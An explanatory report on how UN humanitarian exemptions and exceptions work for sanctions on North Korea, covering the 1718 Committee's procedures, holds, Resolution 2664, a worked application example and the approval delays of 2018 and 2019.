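# Humanitarian exemptions from UN sanctions: holds, Resolution 2664 and exceptions under an AI agreement

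## UN sanctions, exemptions and holds: the basic terms

United Nations sanctions are restrictions that the Security Council places on trade, money or travel to change the conduct of a government, an armed group or an individual. All UN member states must apply them, which they do through their own customs services, banks and courts. A ban on machinery blocks a water pump for a clinic as well as a lathe for a missile factory, so the Council usually leaves some way for humanitarian work to go ahead. It can let a committee of diplomats approve requests one by one, or it can write the permission into the resolution so that nobody has to ask. In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, which used the second method for asset freezes and left the first in place for other sanctions. Governments that agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI models would face a similar choice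 about how to exempt medical and scientific work.

The sanctions on North Korea (officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) use both methods and are the main example in what follows.

### How the Council imposes sanctions, and who runs them

The Security Council has 15 members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Council its power to impose sanctions. Once the Council determines that a threat to international peace exists, Article 41 of that chapter allows it to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or financial links. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against.

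North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) contains the full text. The resolution's bans covered heavy weapons, items useful to nuclear and missile programmes, and luxury goods, but it did not limit fuel. A Reuters report of February 2026, Kim's *UN Security Council to exempt sanctions on humanitarian aid for North Korea* (2026), wrongly dates the resolution to after the country's sixth test, in September 2017, and lists fuel among the goods it banned. The error matters because the bans that now cover pumps, tractors and water tanks came about eleven years after Resolution 1718.

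Resolution 1718 also froze the assets of people and organisations tied to the weapons programmes and barred listed officials from travelling. Later resolutions added a great deal more. Security Council Report, in its *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024), counted among the measures then in force bans on North Korean coal, textiles and seafood, limits on oil, a ban on North Korean workers abroad, restrictions on scientific cooperation, and even a ban on statues. (Security Council Report is an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.)

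The Council cannot meet formally to consider every consignment of hospital equipment, so it creates a sanctions committee to run each set of sanctions, or regime, from week to week. Paragraph 12 of Resolution 1718 set up the committee for North Korea, known as the 1718 Committee, with every Council member on it. The Committee names further people and goods to which the sanctions apply, looks into alleged violations, issues guidelines, decides requests for exemptions and reports to the Council at least every 90 days. It is in effect the Council meeting in private, but with a different decision rule.

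### Why a single member can block

Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In the Security Council itself, only the five permanent members can block a resolution alone. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a draft that would have extended the mandate of the Panel of Experts, which monitored the North Korea sanctions for the Council's 1718 Committee. The mandate ended a month later. If Malta, then an elected member, had cast the only vote against the draft, it would have passed. In the 1718 Committee, an objection from Malta would have blocked a proposal just as one from Russia would.

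An elected member's power to block a committee decision may be formally weaker than a permanent member's. The guidelines of the committee for Haiti, in the version that the United Nations (2023) published, allow the chair to refer a matter to the Security Council when consultations fail to produce consensus. The Council's ordinary voting rule then applies, so nine votes could override an elected member, while a permanent member could still use its veto. In practice, this difference would matter only if nine governments cared enough about a shipment, such as one of pumps, to force a vote on it.

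Council members must also agree on who chairs each sanctions committee. On 1 February 2026, the 1718 Committee had no chair because they were still negotiating these posts, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). An unnamed diplomat told Reuters that on 5 February the Committee unanimously approved 17 aid projects that had been waiting since the first half of 2025.

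### The asset freeze and the sectoral measure

Two kinds of sanction matter most for aid, and the law treats them very differently.

An **asset freeze** is a ban on dealing with the funds or economic resources of listed persons and entities, or making any available to them. Under paragraph 8(d) of Resolution 1718, states must freeze what listed parties own or control on their territory, and must also stop anyone there from giving them funds or resources. The second requirement causes problems for aid groups. For instance, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397* (2017) added North Korea's Ministry of the People's Armed Forces to the list. Without an exception, a charity that paid the ministry to truck rice to a flooded county would breach the freeze.

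A **sectoral measure** is a ban or cap on a class of goods or trade with a whole country. Paragraph 7 of the same resolution forbids all states to supply North Korea with industrial machinery, transport vehicles, or iron, steel and other metals. Paragraph 5 caps refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. These rules apply whether or not anyone involved is on a sanctions list, so states may not supply a steel water tank even to a children's hospital with no connection to the army.

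The asset freeze applies because of who receives something, whereas a sectoral measure applies because of what the thing is. Both can apply to a single delivery, as when a listed ministry takes charge of imported pumps at the port. Resolution 2664 gave aid groups an exception to the asset freeze only. *Implementation Assistance Notice No. 7*, the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee's guidance on humanitarian exemptions, was first issued in 2018. Its June 2023 update confirms this limit and states that anything another measure prohibits still needs the Committee's permission.

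### Exemption, exception and hold

A **case-by-case exemption** is permission a committee grants for one request, before the activity takes place. A **standing exception**, sometimes called a carve-out, is a rule in the resolution that permits a class of activity without any request.

Resolution 2397 contains both standing exceptions and case-by-case exemptions. Paragraph 7, which bans machinery and metals, has a standing exception for spare parts that keep North Korea's civilian passenger aircraft safe to fly, and it lists the models covered, from the An-24 to the Tu-204. A supplier of parts for a listed Tupolev doesn't need the Committee's approval, but a supplier of generators for a hospital does. Under paragraph 4, each shipment of crude oil beyond a yearly allowance needs the Committee's approval in advance, which it can give only if the oil is exclusively for the livelihood of ordinary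 North Koreans.

Writers, including those at the UN, use "exemption" both for permission that a committee grants on request and for a standing rule that makes the request unnecessary. The UN's 2006 summary of Resolution 1718 applied the term to the provisions that let frozen money move for basic needs. The same afternoon, John Bolton, the American ambassador, told the Council that the resolution provided a carve-out for humanitarian relief. Notice No. 7 distinguishes the terms in its passage on Resolution 2664, using "exception" for the standing rule and "exemption" for the Committee's permission. Yet its opening paragraph refers to measures that "contain explicit humanitarian exemptions", some of which require the applicant to obtain an exemption. From here on, this report uses "exemption" only for the permission and "exception" only for the standing rule.

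A few provisions fall in between. Under paragraph 9 of Resolution 1718, a state that wants to release frozen money for food, rent or medicine must notify the Committee, so this is not a standing exception. The state may go ahead unless the Committee decides against it within five working days. If the Committee can reach that negative decision only by consensus, as it reaches every other decision, a single member cannot stop the payment. The same paragraph requires the Committee's approval for "extraordinary" expenses, so a single member can block them. The notification procedure therefore moves the burden of getting all 15 governments to agree from the side that wants the payment to the side that wants to prevent it.

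The third term is the **hold**, a step by which a committee member suspends a decision without rejecting it. Committees make many of their decisions through a written no-objection procedure. The chair circulates a proposed decision, which passes if no member objects or places a hold before a deadline. The Haiti committee's guidelines describe a hold as a request for more time to consider the matter. Members of the 1718 Committee can also place holds, subject to time limits, according to Security Council Report's earlier *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee*. While a hold lasts, a charity waiting for an answer has no letter to show to customs, just as if a member had objected.

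### Paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397

The legal basis for exempting aid to North Korea is one long sentence, paragraph 25 of Resolution 2397, and its parts do different work.

In the first part, the Council reaffirms that the sanctions are "not intended to have adverse humanitarian consequences for the civilian population" or to restrict food aid, humanitarian assistance or other activities "that are not prohibited". This statement of intention permits nothing, and it protects only aid that no measure forbids. An aid worker could not, for example, rely on it to get a crate of steel pipes through customs.

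The middle of the sentence gives the North Korean government the main responsibility for its people's livelihood. The last part says that the Committee may, "on a case-by-case basis, exempt any activity from the ..." in any of the North Korea resolutions. The Committee must first determine that the exemption is necessary to facilitate the work of relief organisations in the country or serves another purpose consistent with the resolutions. This power is very wide, since "any activity" covers pumps, payments and fuel. Paragraph 25 does not require the Committee to grant any exemption, and it sets no deadline for the Committee to answer.

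The preference for case-by-case judgment goes back to the 2006 debate, when Russia's representative, Vitaly Churkin, said that as a matter of principle the humanitarian consequences of sanctions had to be weighed case by case, and that the measures should stay under the strict control of the Council and its committee. The power to exempt also predates Resolution 2397, which the Council adopted in December 2017. Earlier that year, the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee issued a statement titled *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Underlines Humanitarian Exemptions* "to dispel any potential misunderstandings" about the sanctions. In it, the Committee reminded governments that it could already exempt any activity under the earlier resolutions, and that it had done so. Resolution 2397 increased the amount of ordinary aid that needed an exemption, because its ban on all machinery, vehicles and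 metals covers most of the equipment of a rural clinic or a farm project.

The Committee had approved 101 requests under paragraph 25 by 1 April 2024, according to its web page *Humanitarian Exemption Requests*. The approved items include three vehicles for World Health Organization staff, a glass greenhouse, coal briquette machines and a pig house. The figure counts only approvals, so it does not show how many applicants waited or gave up.

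### Why rice needs no exemption and a pump does

No UN measure prohibits sending ordinary food or medicine to North Korea. Paragraph 6 of Resolution 2397 bans North Korea from exporting certain food and agricultural products, but it does not restrict imports. Rice, milk powder and antibiotics therefore do not legally need an exemption, so long as no listed party is involved. Applicants sometimes include them in their requests anyway. The Committee's approval for the charity SAM Care International covers medical equipment, medicine and food, perhaps because a bank or customs officer finds one official letter for the whole cargo easier to trust.

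Whether equipment is banned depends on its customs code. Customs services classify traded goods under the Harmonized System (HS), in which the first two digits of a code give the chapter. The bans in paragraph 7 cover chapters 72 to 89. The Panel of Experts listed which of the goods that aid groups commonly ship it considered prohibited (United Nations, 2019). Pumps for liquids (8413) are banned because they fall in chapter 84. The ban also covers shovels and hoes (8201) and refrigerators (8418). Because it covers refrigeration equipment, vaccination campaigns need an exemption for the cold rooms that keep vaccines usable, although the vaccines themselves may enter freely. UNICEF obtained such an exemption in March 2022.

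The syringe is less clear-cut because its code, 9018, is outside the banned chapters. The Panel still listed it, along with X-ray machines (9022) and hospital beds (9402), reasoning that many such goods contain parts that would be prohibited on their own, such as metal or electronic components. As evidence, it cited the exemption for X-ray machines that the Committee gave UNICEF in October 2018, which it took to imply that the Committee would otherwise have regarded the machines as banned.

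That inference is reasonable but not certain, because an approval shows only that UNICEF asked, and a cautious organisation may ask when it does not have to. The component argument is also hard to limit. The Panel observed that screws, nails and staples are often part of the packaging of aid goods, so on a strict reading a stapled carton of bandages would need the consent of 15 governments. Still, an aid group that disagrees with the Panel takes a risk, because customs officers apply the rule first, using a list of codes. One American organisation sent hygiene kits for North Korean medical facilities, and each kit contained nail clippers, code 821420. Customs in a transit country seized the shipment and released it six weeks later.

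## Applying for an exemption for aid to North Korea

To avoid a seizure like that one, an aid group has to sort its goods before it ships them. It looks up each item's customs code, marks the items that a sectoral measure covers, and asks the 1718 Committee to exempt those. The Eugene Bell Foundation, which treats drug-resistant tuberculosis in North Korea, sorted its supplies this way in August 2023. Its list, which the UN 1718 Committee (2023) published with the approval, labels goods by whether their codes fall under UN sanctions. It even includes 26 one-kilogram bottles of hydrochloric acid for a hospital laboratory (UN 1718 Committee 2023, French copy).

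Some people feared that a formal procedure would encourage groups to ask for more than they need. In *Sanctions Against North Korea and Humanitarian Exemptions*, Do (2018), a researcher at a South Korean institute, recorded the worry that written exemptions make people think all aid needs written approval. Do still expected the Committee's guidance to help aid more than it hindered it. Applications sent to the Committee in New York since then give some support to both views.

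### Who sends the request

Sanctions bind states, so the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee expects a state to apply on an aid group's behalf. The group contacts its government at home or through the country's mission to the UN. Finland applied for Finn Church Aid's school feeding project, and South Korea applied for the charity Medical Aid for Children. In Notice No. 7, the Committee recommends that governments tell applicants how they will handle a request and how long they will take. The notice sets no time limit, so a reluctant government can delay a request for months before the Committee sees it.

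If the government is "unable or in any other way not in a position" to apply, the group can go to the UN Resident Coordinator for North Korea, the senior UN official for the country. Ham writes in *유엔, 미 구호단체 대북 제재 면제 승인…재활 장비 10만7천 달러 상당*, a Korean-language report for the broadcaster VOA, that IGNIS Community, an American nonprofit that treats children with developmental disabilities, used this route in 2026. The Committee approved the request on 18 September. It was the first humanitarian exemption the Committee had confirmed in four months, according to Reddy (2026) in *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children*.

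A group that cannot get help from either its government or the Resident Coordinator may write to the Committee's Secretary, the UN official who handles the Committee's correspondence. The Secretary forwards a request only if the aid is humanitarian and benefits civilians, and the letter covers everything the Committee asks for. The group must also have delivered aid before, in North Korea or elsewhere, or be recognized by its government.

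Some applicants can go straight to the Secretary without trying the other routes:

- UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, and the International Olympic Committee;
- any organisation that has received at least two exemptions in the previous 18 months;
- anyone asking to send urgent aid after a natural disaster or during an outbreak of disease.

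UNICEF, for instance, wrote to the Committee on 11 March 2024 about parts for vaccine refrigeration, and the Committee replied nine days later (UN 1718 Committee, 2024). The 18-month rule is less useful to a small charity. If it sends one large shipment every two years, it never qualifies and must apply through its government each time.

The route determines only who presents the request. All 15 members of the Committee still have to agree to it.

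### What the letter must contain

The Committee asks for a letter on official letterhead and offers two optional templates, one for the project outline and one for the list of goods. The letter should set out:

- what aid the applicant wants to send, and why it needs an exemption;
- who in North Korea will receive the aid, and how the applicant chose them;
- each good or service, with its quantity, specifications and purpose and, as far as possible, its make, model and manufacturer;
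- the planned dates, route, means of transport and ports;
- every known party to the transfer, including North Korean bodies that authorise or support it;
- the payments involved;
- the measures against diversion, such as a monitoring plan.

An annex lists each item again with its quantity, approximate value and shipment date. According to the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee's web page for applicants, the letter should also state whether the Committee may publish its approval and the annex. An applicant that does not yet have some of the information should explain why and say how it will provide what is missing.

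The World Health Organization's request for computer equipment for its Pyongyang office shows how much assurance a well-placed applicant can give. In the annex published by the UN 1718 Committee (2023), WHO named its Geneva headquarters, its regional office in New Delhi and its country office. It also named North Korea's Ministry of Public Health, whose role it limited to approving the import. WHO promised to clear the goods at the port and take physical possession of them itself, and said that only its own staff would use them. A charity that gives equipment to a North Korean hospital would find it harder to give such assurances, because the hospital's staff will use the equipment after the charity's visitors have left.

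### Specifying goods before buying them

Applicants have to choose specific products before they know whether they may send them. South Korea's application for Medical Aid for Children included 12 scanners for dental models. The UN 1718 Committee (2023) lists the scanner's brand, model, camera resolution, weight (12 kg) and scanning time (24 seconds).

A charity that buys an ultrasound machine before its exemption is approved may be unable to ship it. Buying after approval is safer, but by then the supplier's quotation may have expired or the manufacturer may have stopped making the model. The charity can't simply send a different model. When specifications, quantities, shipping arrangements or parties change, the applicant must send the Committee a follow-up letter, and the Committee reviews the changes and adjusts the exemption where it thinks necessary. The notice provides for an "expedited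 timeframe" for such requests but doesn't specify a number of days.

A sensible applicant therefore gets a firm quotation and checks the equipment model before applying, then makes its order conditional on approval. If the Committee had a list of pre-approved goods, applicants would not face this difficulty with common equipment.

### The approval letter and its time limits

If the Committee agrees, it sends a letter stating what the applicant may transfer, with the approved list as an annex. It publishes both on its website while the exemption lasts, so that banks, suppliers and customs officers can check the documents themselves. Applicants may ask the Committee to withhold their names or part of the annex. The notice warns that outsiders may then be unable to verify the exemption, which could delay purchases and delivery.

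An exemption normally lasts nine months from the date of the letter. It is safest to buy goods only after approval, so those nine months have to cover ordering, manufacture, shipping and customs clearance. The Committee also asks applicants to do their utmost to fit each project into three shipments or fewer in that time. An applicant that needs longer should request an extension at least ten business days before the exemption expires. IGNIS's September 2026 exemption runs to 18 June 2027, so it would have to request an extension by about 4 June.

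The Committee can grant a longer period from the start if the applicant justifies it. UNICEF asked for 12 months in its March 2024 request and received them.

### How the guidance changed between 2018 and 2023

The Committee adopted the first version of Notice No. 7 on 6 August 2018, according to the United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Implementation Assistance Notice on Humanitarian Exemption* (2018), so any reference to an April 2018 version is a mistake. The table compares the three versions, and its first column follows the text as Do reproduced it.

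| | August 2018 | November 2020 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal validity | Six months | Nine months | Nine months |
| Direct applicants | UN agencies, the two Red Cross bodies, the Olympic committee | Adds groups with two exemptions in 18 months, and urgent requests | Same as 2020 |
| When a group may go to the Resident Coordinator | Its government is "unable" to apply | Its government is unable "or in any other way not in a position" to apply | Same as 2020 |
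| Detail on goods | Quantities and specifications | Adds make, model, manufacturer and approximate value | Same as 2020 |
| Detail on parties | Those the applicant can identify | Adds an express mention of North Korean entities | Same as 2020 |
| Resolution 2664 | Not yet adopted | Not yet adopted | Explains the exception to the asset freeze |

The Committee presented the 2020 update as a simplification. The United Nations' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Approves Updates to Notice on Exemption Procedure* (2020) highlights the longer validity, the templates, more flexibility over combining shipments, and faster handling of extensions and amendments. These changes helped applicants, and the new wording on governments probably did too, since "unable" might not have covered a government that was merely unwilling. But the Committee also asked for more information about every item,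 so a charity had to make more decisions before applying, even though it could now reach the Committee more easily.

The 2023 update did not change the application procedure. Its new paragraphs cover Resolution 2664 and encourage aid groups to send information about the risk of diversion to the Committee and its Panel of Experts. The notice is still current, although the Panel no longer exists.

### A worked example: 109 items for a clinic in Pyongyang

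In 2022, IGNIS asked to send a second shipment of equipment to a rehabilitation centre in Pyongyang for spinal patients and disabled children. The letters and itemised list that the UN 1718 Committee (2024) published show how the procedure worked over more than two years.

IGNIS, then based in Dallas, requested an exemption on 21 July 2022. The Committee approved it on 12 August for nine months and asked IGNIS to send everything together or in consolidated shipments. North Korea's borders were still closed because of COVID-19. IGNIS asked for more time on 12 April 2023, a month before the exemption expired, and on 4 May the Committee extended it to 4 February 2024.

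IGNIS missed the next deadline under the ten-day rule. It asked for a second extension on 7 March 2024, more than a month after the exemption had run out. The Committee still granted the request on 2 April, extending the exemption to 2 January 2025, but for about eight weeks IGNIS had no current approval to show a customs officer.

The list published with the 2024 letter comes to $525,133.74. These eight entries show the kinds of decision it required:

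| Item | Customs code on the list | Quantity | Total (US$) | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoclave (steam steriliser) | 8419.20 | 1 | 5,000 | China |
| X-ray system, DRGEM Diamond-5A | 9018.12 | 1 | 78,300 | USA |
| Ultrasound system, Philips Affiniti 30 | 9018.12 | 1 | 39,200 | USA |
| Electric hospital beds for children | 9402.10 | 40 | 40,000 | China |
| Steel carts with drawers | 9403.20 | 20 | 5,367.80 | China |
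| Treadmills | 9019.10 | 2 | 5,156 | China |
| Therapy putty, 1 lb tubs | 9056.99 | 10 | 239.90 | USA |
| Toy helicopters | 9406.90 | 3 | 213 | USA |

The autoclave plainly needs an exemption, because its code is in chapter 84 and chapters 72 to 89 are banned. It is the only one of the 109 items with a listed code in those chapters, and it accounts for less than 1% of the value.

The X-ray system and the hospital beds are outside those chapters, but the Panel of Experts considered both types of equipment prohibited because of their parts. The same reasoning would cover the ultrasound system and the treadmills, which contain electronics, and the steel carts. IGNIS had good reason to list these items, because an applicant could dispute whether they are prohibited only at a port, with the goods in a container.

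The putty and the toy helicopters are harder to explain as sanctions risks. IGNIS may have included them because a complete list is easier to check against a packed container. Do's critics could cite these entries as evidence that the procedure is applied to aid that never needed permission.

Several of the codes are also wrong. One entry for putty gives heading 9056, which does not exist in the Harmonized System. Another entry for the same brand gives 9506, so somebody probably swapped two digits. Heading 9406, which the list gives for the helicopters and for dozens of children's chairs and tables, covers prefabricated buildings. The X-ray system has the code for ultrasound scanners. The Committee approved the list anyway, and it does not request customs codes in its notice. But customs officers use the codes, so an applicant should check each one with its freight agent.

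An earlier version of the list, which the UN 1718 Committee (2023) published with the first extension, has no codes and totals $506,408.74. The later total is $18,725 higher because four entries changed. The price of an exercise machine for children's arms and legs doubled to $17,448, the price of an elliptical trainer also doubled, and the entry for two electrical stimulators more than doubled. The fourth change, a $9 fall in the total for some hand exercisers, looks like a typing error. The later list also replaces a set of 58 lacing beads with a set of 108, and the original pocket chart with a different brand.

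Notice No. 7 requires a follow-up letter and a review for changes to specifications. In its letter of April 2024, the Committee mentions only the request for more time. Its members may have reviewed the new list along with the extension, or they may not have compared it with the old one. A specification may have to last for years. IGNIS described its goods, including the beads, in July 2022 and still had permission to ship them in January 2025, by which time a supplier could easily have changed its catalogue.

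### What the approval does not provide

**National licences.** The Committee lifts only the UN's restrictions, and each country involved can still apply its own. IGNIS also needed permission from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. It applied on 30 May 2022, more than seven weeks before it wrote to the UN, and sent OFAC further correspondence on three dates in July, according to OFAC's *License No. DPRK3-2016-337818-3*. The licence allowed IGNIS to work with North Korea's Ministry of Public Health and a Pyongyang medical school hospital. A commentary published with the licence suggests that IGNIS needed a specific licence because the general one for charities covered only limited dealings with the North Korean government. The US has since amended those rules, so the answer may be different for a new applicant.

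In June 2026, OFAC tightened American rules on equipment by publishing a list of medical devices that need its specific authorisation for export to North Korea. The list includes oxygen generators, diagnostic imaging equipment and pumps that move more than one litre a minute (IANS, *US tightens licensing requirements for certain medical device exports to N. Korea*, 2026). Devices not on the list can still be exported under a general licence (PolicyRisk, *Treasury Lists Medical Devices Banned for North Korea*, 2026). Because OFAC's list does not match the UN measures, an American charity has to check each device against both.

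In its 2022 letter, the UN 1718 Sanctions Committee approved IGNIS's financial transactions for the listed goods, but "without prejudice to the relevant commercial decisions", which in practice leaves a bank free to refuse the payment. The Committee said in a November 2020 notice that it was aware of the urgent need for a "stable and risk-free banking channel" and was working to create one. The June 2023 version of the notice repeats the passage word for word.

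Goods for North Korea that a charity buys in China must clear Chinese customs, even if the Committee has approved them. The UN translates the approval letter into all its official languages, including Chinese, but not the annex listing the goods. A charity that expects to need the list in Chinese must therefore supply a Chinese version with its original application. For example, the Spanish and French files for IGNIS's Pyongyang shipment contain the goods list only in Korean and English.

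Translations of the letter can also contain errors. The English letter of August 2022 gave IGNIS nine months, but the Spanish version gives six. The French version of the first extension describes the original exemption as valid until 12 August 2022, which was the day the Committee granted it. A customs officer who read only the French could reasonably question what had been extended. An applicant should compare every version it plans to use with the English before the goods leave.

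For the September 2026 exemption, IGNIS chose goods that all originate in China. The 125 items, worth about $106,751, are for a children's rehabilitation centre at a hospital in Rason, in the north-east of North Korea. VOA's *UN approves US NGO’s medical aid to North Korea* notes that the approval does not confirm shipment or delivery.

**North Korea's consent.** The Committee cleared 17 aid projects in February 2026, but North Korea had been refusing international humanitarian programmes, and it was unclear whether it would accept the aid (Korea JoongAng Daily, *UN Security Council to grant sanctions exemption for humanitarian aid*, 2026). South Korea had the same problem that October, after obtaining an exemption to equip a county hospital near Pyongyang with 1,431 medical devices worth about 9.3 billion won. Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called the plan "an insult to our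 state" (Jeongmin Kim, *Seoul’s plan to send medical aid to North Korea is a ‘provocation’*, 2026).

She objected in particular to the application, Ham wrote, because it mentioned North Korea's shortage of medical equipment and its worsening public health. An applicant can hardly avoid these subjects, since the Committee wants to know what the aid is for and why it needs an exemption. But the government that must let the shipment in may learn what the applicant wrote, so a careful applicant describes the hospital's needs in words that government can accept.

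## How a hold stops a request, and why approvals sped up and stalled

The 1718 Committee's no-objection procedure can be quick, as it was for UNICEF's refrigeration parts in March 2024. But in 2018 and again in 2025, requests for aid projects waited months because one government, by most accounts the United States, held them up.

### Five working days, or nine months

The Committee adopted guidelines for its own work on 20 June 2007 (UN, 2007). As of September 2018, according to Security Council Report, members normally had five working days to respond to a proposed decision. The deadline could be shorter in urgent cases, but was usually at least two working days.

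A member places a hold by asking for more time before the deadline. It doesn't need another member's agreement or have to give a reason. Reuters reported in November 2018 that the United States did not have to explain to the Committee why it kept asking for more time (*U.N. approval for some North Korea aid in limbo as U.S. deliberates*).

The applicant may never learn which government placed the hold. The Committee works in private, and Security Council Report's summary mentions no duty to tell the applicant. Journalists identified the United States in 2018 only because they had seen Committee documents. An applicant whose own government sits on the Committee can ask its diplomats, but most governments have no seat. A charity that doesn't know who has concerns, or what they are, cannot send the details that might resolve them.

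A hold normally lasts no more than six months, but the member can ask for up to three more in "extraordinary circumstances". In 2018 a hold could therefore last longer than the six-month exemption it was delaying. The end of a hold doesn't guarantee approval, because the Committee still decides by consensus and a member that is still unhappy can presumably object outright.

### Why consensus multiplies delay

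Suppose that each of the 15 members independently holds a given request with probability *p*. The request escapes only if all 15 let it pass, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^15. The chance of at least one hold is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^15

Even if every member is easygoing, this number grows quickly. The values of *p* below are invented, to show how the rule behaves.

| Chance that each member holds a request (invented) | At least one hold | At least two holds | Three decisions in a row with no hold |
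|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 26% | 4% | 40% |
| 5% | 54% | 17% | 10% |

If each government holds 5% of requests, more than half of all requests get stuck. The last column matters because a project often needs several decisions. IGNIS needed one approval and two extensions for its clinic shipment, and a hold on any of the three could have left it without a valid letter.

The third column shows what would happen if the Committee required two members to support a hold. With *p* at 5%, the share of requests that get stuck would fall from 54% to 17%.

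Real holds have not followed this pattern. Those that journalists documented came mostly from one state, and independence is a poor assumption for governments that consult each other. If one member holds half of all requests and the other 14 hold none, the chance of a hold is 50%, and it would be the same in a committee of five that included that member. The most reluctant member then determines how quickly requests are approved. The Committee's size still matters over a longer period, because five of the ten elected members are replaced every January and any new member could be the reluctant one. But in practice, aid groups have had more reason to watch one government's policy than to consider the Committee's size.

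### The requests held in 2018

On 8 November 2018, reporters from AFP and Reuters saw Committee documents listing pending requests. One came from Concern Worldwide, Ireland's largest humanitarian agency, for four relief projects. The Irish government had submitted it in August, and the United States had asked for more time. Agrotec, an Italian company working on a European Union food programme, wanted to export tractors, trailers and spare parts, according to AFP's *US delays UN approval of aid for North Korea*. A US charity had been waiting since September.

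The fourth applicant was the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, which wanted to send equipment for a water and sanitation project. A Red Cross official told AFP that the Federation had applied in June, while Reuters took a date of August from the Committee's documents. Both may be right. The Federation could have written in June and filed again after the Committee issued Notice No. 7 on 6 August, or its first letter could have taken two months to become a formal proposal. The measured length of its wait depends on which date is used.

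Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, defended the delays, saying the United States was "going to take our time" to make sure the goods reached people in need and were not diverted to the government. She said Washington had already given North Korea "a lot of carrots" and would not give up the stick until the country had done something to earn relief from sanctions. The Red Cross official replied, in effect, that humanitarian aid was the wrong place to apply pressure. He told AFP that 40% of people lacked access to safe water and that water programmes save lives and slow the spread of disease.

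Russia asked the Security Council to discuss the delays that same day, behind closed doors. Haley accused it of trying to score "brownie points" with North Korea. Russia did have a wider aim, which it shared with China: it wanted the Council to reward Kim Jong Un for his recent diplomacy. Its position had also changed since 2006, when its ambassador insisted on strict committee control of humanitarian cases. The meeting could embarrass the United States but not override the holds, because the United States also has a veto in the Council.

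The UN Security Council 1718 Committee's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)* (2018) contains none of this. Its section on exemptions gives the number of requests the Committee approved that year, but not the number it received or held. The Committee also reports that several UN bodies had written to ask whether their work in North Korea complied with the sanctions, and that it had answered "some of those requests". So even an organisation that only asked whether it needed permission could go without a reply.

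### How much faster did approvals become?

The Committee approved 15 requests under paragraph 25 in 2018 and 38 in 2019, according to the annual reports cited by NK News, a specialist news service on North Korea. Some counts give 16 for 2018, possibly because they include one of two requests the Committee approved that year under different provisions, one about a bank account and the other about a joint venture.

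The usual figures for the average wait are 99 days in 2018 and 15 days in 2019, a fall of 85%. Other accounts put the fall at 71%, but that figure must come from a different set of requests or a different period. Such differences could easily arise, because a request that an aid group filed in September 2018 and the Committee approved in July 2019 can count towards either year, and a request that the Committee approved in two parts can count as a short wait, a long one or both.

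The 15-day average also looks too low to cover everybody who waited. Thirty-eight approvals at 15 days each make 570 days of waiting in total. Two applicants alone account for most of that:

- Agrotec was already waiting on 8 November 2018. O'Kane (2019), in *UN authorises N Korea sanctions exemptions for food aid*, reported that the Committee had authorised its machinery and that the exemption was valid until 25 January 2020. At the usual six months, that puts the approval around 25 July 2019, at least 259 days later.
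- Triangle Génération Humanitaire, a French charity, applied in February 2019. The Committee partially approved the request, allowing two projects for elderly people, and took until 1 August to approve three food security projects, according to NK News. That is at least 154 days.

Without those two, 157 days remain for the other 36 approvals, or a little over four days each. The ordinary deadline is five working days, so this is barely possible even if none of the others was delayed. If the 15 days were working days, the others would average about 11 calendar days each, which is feasible only if there were hardly any other long waits. But there were others. *Loosening the screws*, an opinion column by Burton from September 2019, mentions a Canadian charity, First Steps, that waited months for permission to send 300 stainless-steel cans for soy milk. It also says that the Committee had just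 cleared a backlog dating from 2018.

The average probably leaves out the backlog, or counts only from the latest filing when an applicant files again. It may be fairly accurate for a new, simple request in late 2019, but it does not reflect what happened to Agrotec or Triangle.

The approval counts are more reliable, and splitting them by period gives a better idea of when the pace changed. Burton counts ten exemptions in the first half of 2019 and eight more in July and August, which leaves about 20 for the last four months of the year.

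| Period | Approvals | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | 1.3 |
| January to June 2019 | 10 | 1.7 |
| July and August 2019 | 8 | 4 |
| September to December 2019 | about 20 (by subtraction) | 5 |

Burton counts groups and the Committee counts requests, so the last row could be off by a few. His numbers fit with NK News (2019), which put the year's total at 13 in early August. On these figures, the first half of 2019 was only slightly better than 2018, and the main acceleration came in the summer.

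### Did Notice No. 7 cause the improvement?

Notice No. 7 may have helped increase approvals the following year. Before it was issued in August 2018, aid groups had little official guidance on what to put in an application. The notice provided that guidance, which could have improved applications, given members fewer reasons for doubt and so reduced the number of holds.

This account does not easily explain the holds of autumn 2018. Three months after the Committee adopted the notice, the United States was still holding Concern's request and had also placed a hold on one that arrived in September, after the notice came out. These applications may have been badly prepared, but Haley did not complain about the paperwork. Under the notice, each government could also still ask for more time without giving a reason.

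The notice probably explains part of the rise in approvals in the summer of 2019. Charities first had to learn the format, gather specifications and persuade their governments to apply, so the timing is roughly what one would expect, and the number of approvals depends partly on how many groups apply. But the notice does much less to explain why requests that were already in New York sat there for months and then went through.

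The other possible explanation is a change in American policy. In December 2018 Stephen Biegun, then the US special representative for North Korea, said that Washington would review its restrictions on aid by private and religious groups. If the United States was responsible for most of the holds and then placed fewer, approvals would rise regardless of the guidance. NK News linked the low total for 2018 to complaints of American obstruction.

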